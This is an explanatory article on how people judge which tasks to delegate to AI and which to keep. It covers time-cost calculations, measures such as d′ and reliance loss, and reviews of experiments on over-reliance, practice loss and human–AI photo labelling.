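# Teaching people to recognize tasks they should not delegate to AI

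## What is the difference between choosing a task for AI and judging its answer?

Deciding whether to give AI a task comes before judging its answer and takes a different skill. Familiar advice about using AI well concerns the answer, such as looking up the sources, running the code and distrusting a confident tone. The earlier decision gets less attention. A person can be very good at judging answers and still be unable to recognize which tasks are better kept for themselves.

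Suppose a woman has to split the cost of a weekend away among five friends. She gives a chatbot photos of fourteen receipts and gets back a table of who owes what. She checks the table against each receipt, finds that the AI has read a 7 as a 1 on a restaurant bill, corrects it and sends her friends the right amounts. She checked the answer well, but using the AI saved her no work, because she still had to go through every receipt and could have added them up with a calculator as she went.

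She made two decisions. The *delegation decision* is whether to give a task to AI or do it oneself, made before seeing any output. The *adoption decision* is whether to accept, change or reject an AI output after seeing it. She got the adoption decision right but the delegation decision wrong. Taking more care over the table would not have helped, because that care was what took up her time.

The two decisions require different knowledge. Someone judging an answer can check it against a receipt, a statute or a test. Someone deciding whether to ask can only predict how well the system will do the task, how well and how fast she would do it herself, how long she will need to check the result, and what she will lose by not doing the work. Several of these predictions require *metaknowledge*, which means knowing the extent of one's own knowledge and abilities. The feedback also differs. She learns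 something about the AI when she catches a wrong figure, but she usually learns nothing when she delegates a task she should have kept, because the result is right and she never finds out how long the task would have taken with a calculator.

*Delegation judgement* is the ability to tell, before using AI, which tasks suit it and which do not. One sign of it is *abstention*, deciding not to use AI on a task even though it is available. A person could have good delegation judgement and still be bad at checking AI's answers. Her weak checking will do little harm if she gives AI only tasks it almost never gets wrong. The two skills overlap because one of several things a sensible person considers before delegating a task is whether she will be able to check the answer.

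### Reasons to keep a task

A task may be unsuitable for AI for five reasons: the AI may do it worse than the person would; the result may take too much work to check; asking the AI may take longer than doing the task; the person may need the practice; or law, confidentiality or responsibility may require a human. Checking the answer carefully guards against the first problem but not the other four.

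In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed thirteen interns and junior software developers in Brazil about how they choose between AI and manual work. Whether they could check the result mattered more to them than deadlines or the complexity of the task. One developer used AI only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. The group gave AI page layouts, routine database operations, half-remembered syntax and automated tests. They kept for themselves architecture decisions, anything whose context spread across several code repositories, and business rules, meaning the client's own policies written into software. One developer had let AI implement a business rule in a financial project without mastering the rule himself. The client noticed the error, and the team had to roll the work back.

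These are people's own accounts of their delegation decisions, from a convenience sample, and they may be unreliable. Nearly all the participants said that AI makes developers dependent, and nearly all denied that it had happened to them.

Their list of tasks to keep also includes those that are faster to do by hand, whether or not the person could check the AI's answer. In early 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that the time lost on such tasks can outweigh the time AI saves on others, even for experts. It let 16 experienced open-source developers use AI on a random selection of their tasks, and they took 19% longer with AI than without it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalyzed the data and found them consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The average therefore doesn't show which tasks the developers should have done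 by hand.

The two decisions differ most clearly when people need practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, one group with an AI assistant and the other without. The researchers had given the assistant the correct solutions, so a participant who typed "answer?" and copied the reply was right to accept it every time. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had started with the AI solved 57% of them, against 73% in the group that had worked unaided. They also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

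The researchers in that experiment used the practice problems to screen out people who could not do basic fractions, so weak participants could pass with the AI's help. A larger repeat used a test beforehand instead. The gap in solved problems narrowed, with the AI group solving 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a reading comprehension version, the AI group solved 76% against 89% and skipped 8% against 1%. In the fractions repeat, the loss was concentrated among participants who said they had used the AI to get answers directly. They later solved 65% alone, but because they chose to use the AI that way, the comparison cannot prove that doing so caused the loss.

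Liu and colleagues tested people right after 10 to 15 minutes with the assistant, so the effect of months of use remains unknown. Some of the gap may also reflect practice that the unaided group got and the AI group missed, rather than harm from using AI. For someone who needs the practice, the result is the same. Practice also builds the ability to check answers. As Bastos and Ribeiro point out, developers used to learn to judge code by writing it, and juniors now hand over part of that writing to AI.

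Checking an AI's answer cannot undo a breach of confidentiality, because a person who pastes a client's private file into a chatbot discloses it at that moment. Responsibility can also make a task unsuitable for AI, whatever the quality of the answer. Rules and duties, such as a profession's outright ban on certain uses of AI, determine which tasks a person must do themselves. Experiments cannot establish that a juror ought to reach a verdict in person, and surveys can at most show whether people recognize such tasks. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), five respondents considered serving on a jury. They scored it 4.6 out of 5 on the need to hold someone accountable for mistakes, and they wanted almost no AI involvement. But they also scored their trust in the AI's ability at 1.2 out of 5, so their answers do not show whether they were reluctant because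 of duty or because they doubted the AI's ability.

### What an answer costs in time

A person can estimate whether delegating a task to AI will save time. Suppose a task takes her 30 minutes by hand. With AI, it takes 5 minutes to ask and 10 to check, and there is a 30% chance that she will have to redo the work by hand. The expected time is 5 + 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 24 minutes, so using AI saves her 6. If checking takes 25 minutes instead, perhaps because the sources are scattered, the expected time rises to 5 + 25 + 0.3 × 30 = 39 minutes, and she should do the task herself, even though the AI is just as accurate as before. Even if the AI never failed, she would spend 5 + 25 = 30 minutes, the same as doing the task by hand.

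Write h for the minutes by hand, a for asking, c for checking and p for the chance of a redo. Asking saves time only if

a + c < (1 − p) × h.

In the example, the right-hand side is 21 minutes, so if she spends 5 minutes asking, she can spend up to 16 minutes checking. She has to guess all four numbers before the AI answers.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, made the same calculation with measured averages. Experts took 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-4o's draft beat the expert's own work 12.5% of the time. On those figures, trying GPT-4o first and redoing the drafts that fell short would take about 464 minutes per task, an hour longer than working without AI. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, which brought the total down to about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced a draft about 90 times faster than an expert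 did the job, but with review and redoing included, the process was 1.12 times faster.

Both models are now well out of date. The calculation also understated the time they could save, because it assumed that every draft rated below the expert's would be completely redone, although experts most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable but weaker. Lijo dropped that assumption and got a range from 1.12 to 3.56 times faster. Review time sets the top of that range, because reviewing a draft takes 27% as long as doing the job, and anyone who reviews every draft must spend that time however good the drafts become. These figures are projections for a hypothetical workflow, and no expert in the study chose between asking the AI and doing the task themselves.

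All these sums assume that checking catches every error. Go back to the task with 10 minutes of checking, and suppose that the person spots only two bad answers in three. She now redoes the work 20% of the time instead of 30%, and her expected time falls to 5 + 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 21 minutes. By the clock she has improved. But one piece of work in ten now goes out wrong, and somebody will have to deal with it. Lijo proposes dividing the minutes saved by the extra errors let through, which gives the price per error at which the tool stops paying. Here that is 9 ÷ 0.1 = 90 minutes. If a missed error costs more than an hour and a half to put right, she should have done the task by hand. (This supposes that her own work would have been free of errors. If she slips too, only the additional errors count.)

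Over-reliance, which means using or accepting AI where one does better without it, can therefore look efficient. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is checks less and finishes sooner. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average and the AI errs often enough, that worker appears to save about 12 minutes a task but loses 33.5 once the consequences of missed errors are counted. Lijo tested the prediction on AI reviewers, not on people. A reviewing model let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of cases when told to expect errors in 3% of drafts, and in none when told the true rate of 30%.

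Whether someone should delegate a task therefore depends on how carefully they will actually judge the AI's answer before using it. Someone who knows she skims answers should ask less often than a careful colleague with the same task and AI.

### The capability frontier

The chance of a bad answer is hard to estimate because AI ability is uneven. The *capability frontier*, which many writers call the jagged frontier, is the boundary between tasks a given AI system does well and tasks it does badly. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* describes AI's strengths and weaknesses as counterintuitive and changing over time. It traces the idea to an experiment in which skilled workers' performance fell by an average of 19 percentage points when they used AI for tasks beyond the frontier.

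In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) assembled 544 short tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped the tasks into families of four very similar versions and ran every version six times on each of 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each, for a total of sixteen correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

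Some of the drop is expected because sixteen independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only 61% of the time. The models beat that figure because their failures cluster on particular tasks, but those clusters are hard to predict. Among the top twelve models, most task families with any failure had it in just one of the four versions, and the model solved the other three every time. Someone deciding what to delegate may see the AI succeed at one task and conclude that it can do similar ones, but a change of layout or wording may be enough to make it fail.

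Her own sense of what is difficult will not help her much. Across 19 kinds of task, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest tasks, though people had little trouble with them. Mistakes of visual perception, like the misread 7 on the restaurant bill, made up 73% of all wrong answers.

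Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed while the tasks were being written, so their failure rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They also did not find that people are better at these tasks overall. Human raters, each working alone without tools, got 90.8% of the original versions right, which is below the leading models' scores on a single try. The raters did not repeat the tasks sixteen times, so the study doesn't compare their consistency with the models'. The finding that models perform unevenly is well supported. "The AI does it worse than I do" can be true of a particular task, person and model, but it is rarely safe to generalize beyond them.

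It also goes out of date. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 met the sixteen-answer standard on 49.7% of the families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, met it on 73.7%. On the visual tasks, the rate rose from 30.5% to 62.4%. METR had originally found that AI slowed developers down, but in a follow-up in late 2025, developers returning from that study took about 18% less time with AI. Lijo notes, however, that there were only nine of them and that METR warned of selection effects. Someone who learned in early 2025 to keep a certain coding task away from AI may now be under-relying on it, which means rejecting AI where it would help.

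Some reasons for keeping a task stop applying sooner than others. Inferior work by the AI stops being a reason as soon as a better model arrives, and people spend less time asking as systems need less explanation. The time spent checking is slower to fall, because a better model saves that time only when the person has good grounds to stop checking. Lijo works through a case in which a missed error wastes ten hours and finding one takes five minutes on average. Checking then remains worthwhile until the AI errs in fewer than about 0.85% of drafts. To establish that with 95% confidence, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors, which few people will ever do for their own tasks.

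Better models do not reduce people's need for practice. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the AI already had the right answers, so greater accuracy would have changed nothing. A better model also does not change who is responsible for a verdict. These reasons not to delegate can still lapse if a skill falls out of use or a legislature changes the law.

### What people prefer to hand over

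Lubars and Tan explain people's preferences about delegating tasks to AI with four factors. *Motivation* covers how much a person enjoys the task, wants to master it or values the outcome. *Difficulty* covers the effort, expertise, social skill and creativity the task demands, and how confident the person is that they can do it. *Risk* covers accountability, unpredictability and the harm a failure would cause. *Trust* is the belief that the AI is able to do the task, can explain its actions and will act in the person's interest.

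Researchers surveyed workers on an online platform about 100 tasks and collected about a thousand ratings of how much AI involvement they would want, from none to full automation. No task drew an average preference for full automation. Trust in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with respondents' preferences, at 0.52 for tasks they imagined doing themselves and 0.59 for tasks they imagined giving to someone else, such as an expert. Respondents wanted less AI for tasks that called for social skill or creativity. Risk and motivation showed no significant relation to preference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

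Motivation still seemed able to decide individual cases. Respondents trusted AI about as much to read their child a bedtime story as to schedule an important business meeting, but they wanted AI to be far less involved in the story. A parent who chooses to read the story themselves is not misjudging AI. Respondents also disagreed widely about the same task, as one would expect if the answer depends partly on the person.

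The framework describes people's preferences reasonably well, but it would be a poor guide to what they should delegate. Its four factors leave out the time it takes to ask the AI and the effort of checking its answer. The part of the framework closest to the need for practice is the wish to master a task, which had no detectable relationship to what respondents wanted to delegate. Trust was the factor most strongly related to their preferences, but it is a belief about the AI and can be mistaken. Respondents were also judging the systems of 2019, which were very unlike today's.

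*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) also finds that trust is the leading factor in how much people want to delegate. The survey, conducted between April and July 2026, asked 289 American adults who had used AI to judge nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, and say how much of each task an AI agent should do if it could do all of it. Respondents were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and most reluctant to hand over mental health and emotional support, where they chose no automation in 31.8% of answers. With other factors held constant, one extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about half a point more automation.

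Worry about privacy had no such independent relation, even though confidentiality is one of the better reasons for not delegating a task. The analysis may understate the role of this worry because it held trust constant, which would hide any effect that comes from lowering trust. As in the earlier survey, participants stated preferences about imagined tasks and made no actual delegation decisions.

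The gap between what people want AI to do and what is suitable for it to do is clearest in learning tasks. Only 9.7% of answers about these tasks asked for no automation, the lowest share in any of the nine areas, although learning is where people most often need to do the work themselves. Some of this willingness may be harmless. When Wheeler and colleagues asked people to describe in their own words how the AI should take part, 66.2% of the usable replies, across all areas, asked it to help, guide, suggest or explain. The more successful AI users in the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues did something similar. Those who said they had used the assistant for hints or clarification later solved 76% of the final problems without it, compared with 77% in the group that never had it.

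## How can delegation judgement be measured?

To measure delegation judgement, a researcher has to give people both tasks they should do themselves and tasks they should give to AI, and record their choices before showing them any AI output. The easiest result to report is the *delegation rate*, the share of tasks a person gives to AI. This rate alone does not measure judgement, because someone who chooses well and someone who chooses at random can have the same rate.

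Suppose Ana and Ben each get the same twenty tasks, ten that suit AI and ten that do not. Ana delegates eight of the suitable tasks and two of the unsuitable ones. Ben delegates five of each. Both have a delegation rate of 50%, but Ana made the right choice on sixteen tasks and Ben on ten, which is what he could expect from tossing a coin.

They differ in *discrimination*, meaning how much more often a person delegates suitable tasks than unsuitable ones. Psychologists often express it with d′ ("d-prime"), an index from signal detection theory, which deals with how people tell real signals from noise:

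d′ = z(share of suitable tasks delegated) − z(share of unsuitable tasks delegated)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Ana's d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68, and Ben's is 0.

Now suppose Ben reads a warning about AI errors and then delegates only two suitable tasks and two unsuitable ones. His misuse has fallen by 60%, so the warning would appear successful in a study that counted only wrong delegations. But he has also stopped delegating three tasks that AI would have done well. He is still right on ten of the twenty tasks, and his d′ is still 0.

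The theory assumes that each task gives a person some impression of how well it suits AI, and that they delegate when the impression is strong enough. The index d′ measures how far apart the impressions of suitable and unsuitable tasks are, whatever threshold the person uses. Ben's warning changed only his threshold. If Ana raised her threshold until she delegated just half of the suitable tasks, she would delegate about 5% of the unsuitable ones. The difference between her two percentages would shrink from 60 points to 45, but her d′ would stay at 1.68 because she could tell the tasks apart as well as before.

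With only ten tasks of each kind, Ana's score has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.25, and halving that would take four times as many tasks. The index is therefore better suited to comparing groups than to grading one person. It also requires both kinds of task. If every task in an experiment suits AI, the researcher cannot calculate the second share, and the people who delegate most appear to have the best judgement.

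### When some mistakes cost more

Counting right and wrong choices treats all mistakes as equal. If delegating a suitable task saves 10 minutes and delegating an unsuitable one wastes 10, Ana saves an hour overall, and Ben breaks even both before and after the warning.

If a wrong delegation wastes an hour instead, perhaps because the error reaches a client, Ana loses 40 minutes (80 − 120) and would have done better without AI. Ben loses 250 minutes before the warning and 100 after it. The warning saves him 150 minutes, even though it doesn't make him better at telling which tasks to delegate.

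Ana could save time overall without learning anything new about AI if she used a much stricter threshold for delegating. With these stakes, the best threshold for someone with her d′ would have her delegate about 41% of suitable tasks and 3% of unsuitable ones, saving about 24 minutes on average. Good delegation therefore takes both the ability to tell suitable tasks from unsuitable ones and a threshold that fits the stakes.

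The two can be scored together as a share of the best achievable gain. Gains are measured against the better of two fixed policies, delegating everything or delegating nothing, which here saves 0 minutes. A perfect chooser would save 100 minutes on these twenty tasks. Ana achieves 60% of the possible gain when each mistake loses 10 minutes and −40% when each loses an hour. A study of a trivia tournament used a similar measure to compare players with ideal play. The score shows how much a person's choices were worth, but not whether someone with a low score delegated too much, too little or the wrong tasks.

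### How much people rely on AI, and on which cases

Researchers have many measures of reliance on AI, but most score whether people adopt the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed the recent literature and found three common ways of defining reliance. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), all three classify a case by the AI's advice and the person's final answer, and two also use the person's initial answer. Relative AI reliance, for instance, is the proportion of cases in which a person starts out wrong and switches to the AI's correct answer, so it can't be calculated for someone who never asked the AI.

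*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that over-reliance also includes delegating when delegation is undesirable. Before-and-after measures cover only whether people accept wrong outputs.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also start from the adoption decision, but their method could be adapted. They imagine a person who has formed her own answer, sees the AI's answer and chooses between them. Her reliance level is the probability that she follows the AI when the two answers differ. They then compare four average payoffs:

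- **R₀, the baseline**, comes from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever does better on average.
- **R, the benchmark**, comes from an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information as the person and makes the best choice in each case.
- **Rₘ, the constrained benchmark**, comes from an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but can choose in which cases.
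- **B** is what the real person achieves.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that choosing case by case could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases.

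Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, which making participants more suspicious of AI in general would not have fixed.

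In another reanalyzed experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at it than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker could barely do better than always following the AI, so participants had almost no chance to show that they could tell when to rely on it and when not to. A delegation test made up almost entirely of tasks that suit AI would have the same flaw.

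These benchmarks are estimates, and they can make real people look worse than they are. When every case is different, an ideal decision-maker fitted to the experiment's own data in effect knows the right answers in advance. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a coarser benchmark that avoids this problem and reached the same conclusions.

If each mistake wastes 10 minutes, the two losses can also be calculated for Ana and Ben. Both delegated ten tasks, and an ideal chooser delegating that many would pick the ten suitable ones and save the full 100 minutes, so neither has any reliance loss. Ana's discrimination loss is 40% and Ben's is 100%. After the warning, Ben delegates four tasks, on which an ideal chooser would save 40 minutes, so his reliance loss rises to 60%. His discrimination loss falls to 40%, the same as Ana's, even though he still chooses at random, because delegating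 fewer tasks gives him less to lose by picking the wrong ones. Discrimination loss therefore measures the savings lost to poor discrimination at a given delegation rate, and a researcher studying the skill itself also needs d′.

The framework would need substantive changes before it could be used to assess decisions made before any output exists. Guo and colleagues' decision-maker compares two answers, while someone deciding whether to delegate usually has neither. The ideal chooser should know only what a person could know at that point, such as the wording of the task and how she and the AI have done on similar ones. Otherwise, people would score worse because of AI failures that nobody could have foreseen. The payoff would also have to include the time spent asking the AI and checking its answer.

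The hardest part of measuring delegation judgement would be finding out what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. Nobody can do the same task twice with a fresh mind. Very similar tasks are a risky substitute, since Kelly and colleagues found that models often failed just one of four closely matched versions. A researcher could instead record each person's choice, then randomly assign them to do the task with or without AI. With enough people, this would show how each task turns out with and without AI, including for people assigned the option they didn't choose.

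### Measures that are easier to collect

Measuring discrimination or the share of the best achievable gain requires working out which tasks suit AI. The other common measures don't require this, but they leave out something important.

| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (d′) | Many choices on both suitable and unsuitable tasks, and an answer key | The cost of each mistake |
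| Share of the best achievable gain | The value of each task done with AI and without it | Whether the person delegated too much, too little or the wrong tasks |
| Agreement between rating and choice | A person's rating of each task's suitability, and their choice | Whether the rating is correct |
| Questionnaire | People's reports of their habits and attitudes | What they do when a task arrives |
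| Knowledge test of AI literacy | Questions about AI with settled answers | Whether they apply the knowledge, and how well they know their own abilities |

Researchers can use data such as Pinski's task-fit ratings to calculate how closely people's ratings match their delegation choices, which shows whether people act on their own views. Someone who misjudged every task but acted on those judgements would still get a perfect score. Adding an answer key helps separate people who do not recognize an unsuitable task from people who recognize it and delegate it anyway. Teaching people about AI might help the first group, but it would do little for someone who knowingly delegated an unsuitable task because they were tired.

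Questionnaires are cheap and can reach thousands of people, but self-reports did not predict behavior in a French school study. A small experiment with professionals also gives reason to doubt them. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 employees of a large technology company spend half an hour on a data science task with an AI agent. Beforehand, participants rated how involved they usually stay when working with AI, from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (full human involvement). Two researchers then rated the recorded sessions on the same scale.

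The twelve participants with less data science expertise had rated their own involvement an average of 1.08 points higher than the researchers did. Seven of them overstated it and none understated it. The eight experts had rated theirs an average of 0.12 points lower than the researchers did, although some overstated it and others understated it. Part of the gap may arise because participants described their usual work and then faced an unfamiliar task. But only four of the twenty changed their rating after doing the task.

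Ma and colleagues also found no significant link between participants' trust in AI and the quality of their work, although trust correlated strongly with their confidence in that work (0.68).

One advantage of a knowledge test is that people can't raise their scores by overrating themselves. It can check, for instance, whether a pupil knows that "AI is always correct" is a myth. But a pupil who knows this may still be unable to predict which homework problems a chatbot will get wrong. A question about AI also doesn't show whether the pupil could do the homework faster without it.

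### Tests and scales from 2025 and 2026

Several recent frameworks name the delegation decision as a skill. *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), by the OECD and the European Union, sets out 19 competences for primary and secondary schools. One is to decide "whether to use AI systems based on the nature of the task." Deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI's output is a separate competence.

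The competences come with classroom activities rather than scored test questions. At the basic level of the delegation competence, pupils follow their teacher's guidance in matching tools to schoolwork, so a correct answer is one that agrees with the teacher. At the intermediate level, the teacher calls out everyday tasks and pupils walk to a corner of the room marked "AI Only," "AI-Supported," "Human Only" or "Not Sure." They defend their choice and change corners if a classmate convinces them. At the advanced level, pupils decide which steps of writing an essay need their own voice and reasoning.

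The corners exercise lets pupils choose to abstain, and arguing about it may teach them something. But it has no answer key, so a teacher who counted the pupils who ended up in each corner would learn only who had argued well.

Another activity in the framework comes closer to measuring delegation judgement. Teams make the same product twice under time pressure, once with AI and once without, so they produce their own evidence about both ways of working. They decide in advance which steps to give the AI, then compare the results and revise their division of work. A single comparison could still mislead them, especially if practice on the first version improves the second.

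PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will assess media and AI literacy in 2029. In the first draft of the *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* (2026), Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues mention the case for teaching critical and ethical thinking to help students decide when and how to use AI. In their example task, students analyze a news website in a simulated browser. According to Media & Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students' Media and AI Literacy*, the simulations will also include generative AI tools.

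Such a simulation could record whether a student opens the AI tool at all. This would measure delegation judgement only if some tasks went better without the tool and students knew they could ignore it. The test is still three years away, so there are no student results to validate it.

*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) measures what people do instead of what they report. It builds on a framework by Dakan and Feller (2025), who define delegation as setting goals and deciding "whether, when and how" to engage with AI. Of the framework's 24 behaviors, 11 are visible in a chat. Anthropic used Claude to mark each of these as present or absent in 9,830 conversations from a single week. People refined their requests over several turns in 85.7% of conversations and, according to Anthropic's chart of the results, clarified their goal before asking for help in 51.1%.

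All of these people had already decided to use Claude. Anyone who sensibly did a task by hand left no conversation to score. The woman with the fourteen receipts should have used a calculator, but she would probably do well on the index because she caught the misread 7 and had it corrected. The index is now used to score individuals too. In *Getting Feedback from Claude*, Hobbs describes receiving a scorecard based on her 20 most recent interactions. A user trying to raise such a score would have no reason to do more tasks without Claude.

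Anthropic found that the frequencies were stable from day to day and across six languages. That makes them a reliable description of one week's chats, but it doesn't show that the behaviors lead to better work.

A scale of human-agent collaboration offers some evidence on that point. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, paired 93 freelance workers with AI agents on tasks from their own occupations and collected 386 sessions. Two of the five agents in the study, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, also graded the finished work from 0 to 100. To separate the worker's contribution from the agent's, the researchers modeled each grade as a sum:

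grade = agent's skill + worker's skill + random error

The model can estimate both skills because workers used different agents and each agent worked with many workers. The number of Anthropic's 11 behaviors that a worker showed correlated with the grade at 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in grades. The number of messages a worker sent was not significantly related to the grade.

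Workers in the top quarter for estimated skill beat the same agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, compared with 27% for those in the bottom quarter. Part of that gap arises because Shao and colleagues sorted the workers by scores estimated from the same sessions. Each score is also based on only about four sessions, and the researchers warn employers against using it to screen people.

On 135 pieces of work, the automatic grades had a correlation of 0.72 with scores based on official, human-written criteria. But every worker had to use an agent, so there was no unaided work for comparison. The scale therefore can't be used to identify tasks that workers should have kept, and it gives no credit for recognizing them. Workers who said they were comfortable delegating scored slightly higher (a correlation of 0.24), but comfort with delegating is useful only on tasks that suit AI.

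### Who writes the answer key?

All the stronger measures depend on someone correctly labelling which tasks are unsuitable. Labelling errors make good judges look worse than they are. If one task in ten is mislabelled at random, Ana's expected d′ drops from 1.68 to about 1.29, and with one in five it drops to 0.94. Ben's expected d′ doesn't change, because he was guessing.

A panel of experts could label which tasks to delegate, but labels that ignore who is doing the task will often be wrong. Suppose a task takes 5 minutes to ask an AI to do and 10 minutes to check, with a one-in-five chance that the person will have to redo it by hand. An accountant who could do it by hand in 10 minutes should not delegate it, since asking and checking alone take 15. A beginner who would need an hour should delegate it, with an expected time of 5 + 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes, provided she can check it as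 quickly and as well as the accountant. A fair answer key therefore needs data on each person's speed, accuracy and checking, or at least separate labels for different skill levels.

Whether someone delegated well also depends on which outcome matters. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, participants who stayed more involved tended to finish less of the task (a correlation of −0.59) but understand the result better (0.73). One designer sent the agent two prompts and handed in all the required parts, but scored zero on understanding. Another spent the session asking questions and built nothing that counted towards the task. The first designer delegated well if the employer wanted a finished document, but not if the employer wanted someone who could explain it.

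Finished work could be misleading too. Eleven of the fifteen submitted models had a basic flaw that made their predictions look far more accurate than they were, and none of the eleven people who submitted them noticed. Scoring completeness alone would have given them credit for delegating. With 20 participants and a half-hour limit, the study can't establish how common these trade-offs are, but it shows that a single task can produce opposite verdicts on delegation.

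Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance is harder to detect in life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements, which lack clear benchmarks for a correct answer. A researcher could ask people beforehand what they want from a task, such as finishing it quickly or learning from it, and score each choice against that aim. A parent who wants to read the bedtime story herself would then be scored as right not to delegate it. This method can't detect when the aim itself is a mistake, as when a student wants only to finish the exercises before an exam.

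Labels based on how well AI performs also go out of date as models improve. The answer key needs a date and the exact model version, and someone has to rerun the tasks when the model changes. Otherwise the test will favor people who remember last year's failures over those who have kept up with AI.

A researcher can keep a test's answer key from going out of date by building the test around a fixed AI system with known weaknesses and letting people practice with it first. This test measures how well people learn the limits of an unfamiliar system, a skill that may or may not carry over to the chatbot they use at work. A researcher can also include only clear-cut tasks, on which the key is least likely to be wrong. People will then do better on the test than in daily life, where many tasks are borderline.

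The most durable labels come from rules, such as a hospital's ban on pasting patient records into a public chatbot. But someone who memorized the rules could score perfectly on tasks labelled this way without knowing which permitted tasks AI would do badly.

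## How well do people choose without training?

Only a few experiments have recorded the delegation decision itself. In most of them, untrained people had some sense of which tasks to delegate but gained little from it, and sometimes they would have done better by following one rule for every task, such as always using the AI. They keep some tasks that an AI would do more accurately, and they ask a chatbot some questions they could have answered faster themselves.

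### Delegating to an AI of known accuracy

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, asked online workers to label 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. For each photo, the worker chose among ten labels, each illustrated with sample pictures. One group worked alone. Another group could press a button to hand any photo to an image-recognition program. The researchers told this group beforehand how accurate the program was but never showed them its answers, so the workers decided only whether to delegate, not whether to adopt an answer. They earned 5 cents for every correct label, whether it came from them or from the program.

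People working alone labelled 71.7% of the photos correctly, and the program on its own got 77.0%. People who could delegate photos to the program got 74.0%, which was not significantly better than working alone. They would have scored higher by delegating every photo.

The researchers then reversed the roles. The program kept a photo if its confidence in its best label was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise passed it to a person. Accuracy rose to 87.0%, and only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the program alone. The researchers calculated these results afterwards, using the answers of a third group who had labelled all 100 photos. Someone who always knew whether the program or the person would be right could have reached about 90%. The program's delegation achieved about 78% of the best possible gain over always using the program, while people's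 delegation achieved about −23%, meaning that it lowered accuracy.

Fügener and colleagues considered three explanations: people might dislike algorithms, not know a good strategy, or not know which photos they could label correctly. In a second experiment, 453 workers rated their certainty about each photo from 1 to 4. The researchers let one group choose freely which photos to delegate, advised a second group to delegate every photo rated below 4, and applied that rule automatically for a third.

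People followed the advice, raising the delegation rate from 13.1% to 34.2%, which is hard to explain if they disliked algorithms. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Applying the rule automatically brought accuracy to 77.5%, about what the program achieved alone.

On photos that at least 70% of people could label, workers rated themselves more certain about the ones that more people got right, and delegated those less often. On the 41 harder photos, neither their certainty nor their delegation had any detectable relation to how many people got the photo right. Fügener and colleagues concluded that the workers lacked metaknowledge. The workers delegated the photos that felt difficult, but that feeling poorly predicted which ones they would get wrong.

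That diagnosis fits the hard photos well, but the workers had some sense of their own ability. When those who chose freely kept a photo, their accuracy rose with their certainty, from 43% at the lowest level to 52%, 68% and then 87% at the highest. They could have made better use of that sense, since they kept many photos they were unsure about even though a program with 77% accuracy was available. (The program may also have been less accurate than usual on those photos.) The advice corrected their threshold for delegating but did not improve their discrimination among the hard photos, which limited what they could gain.

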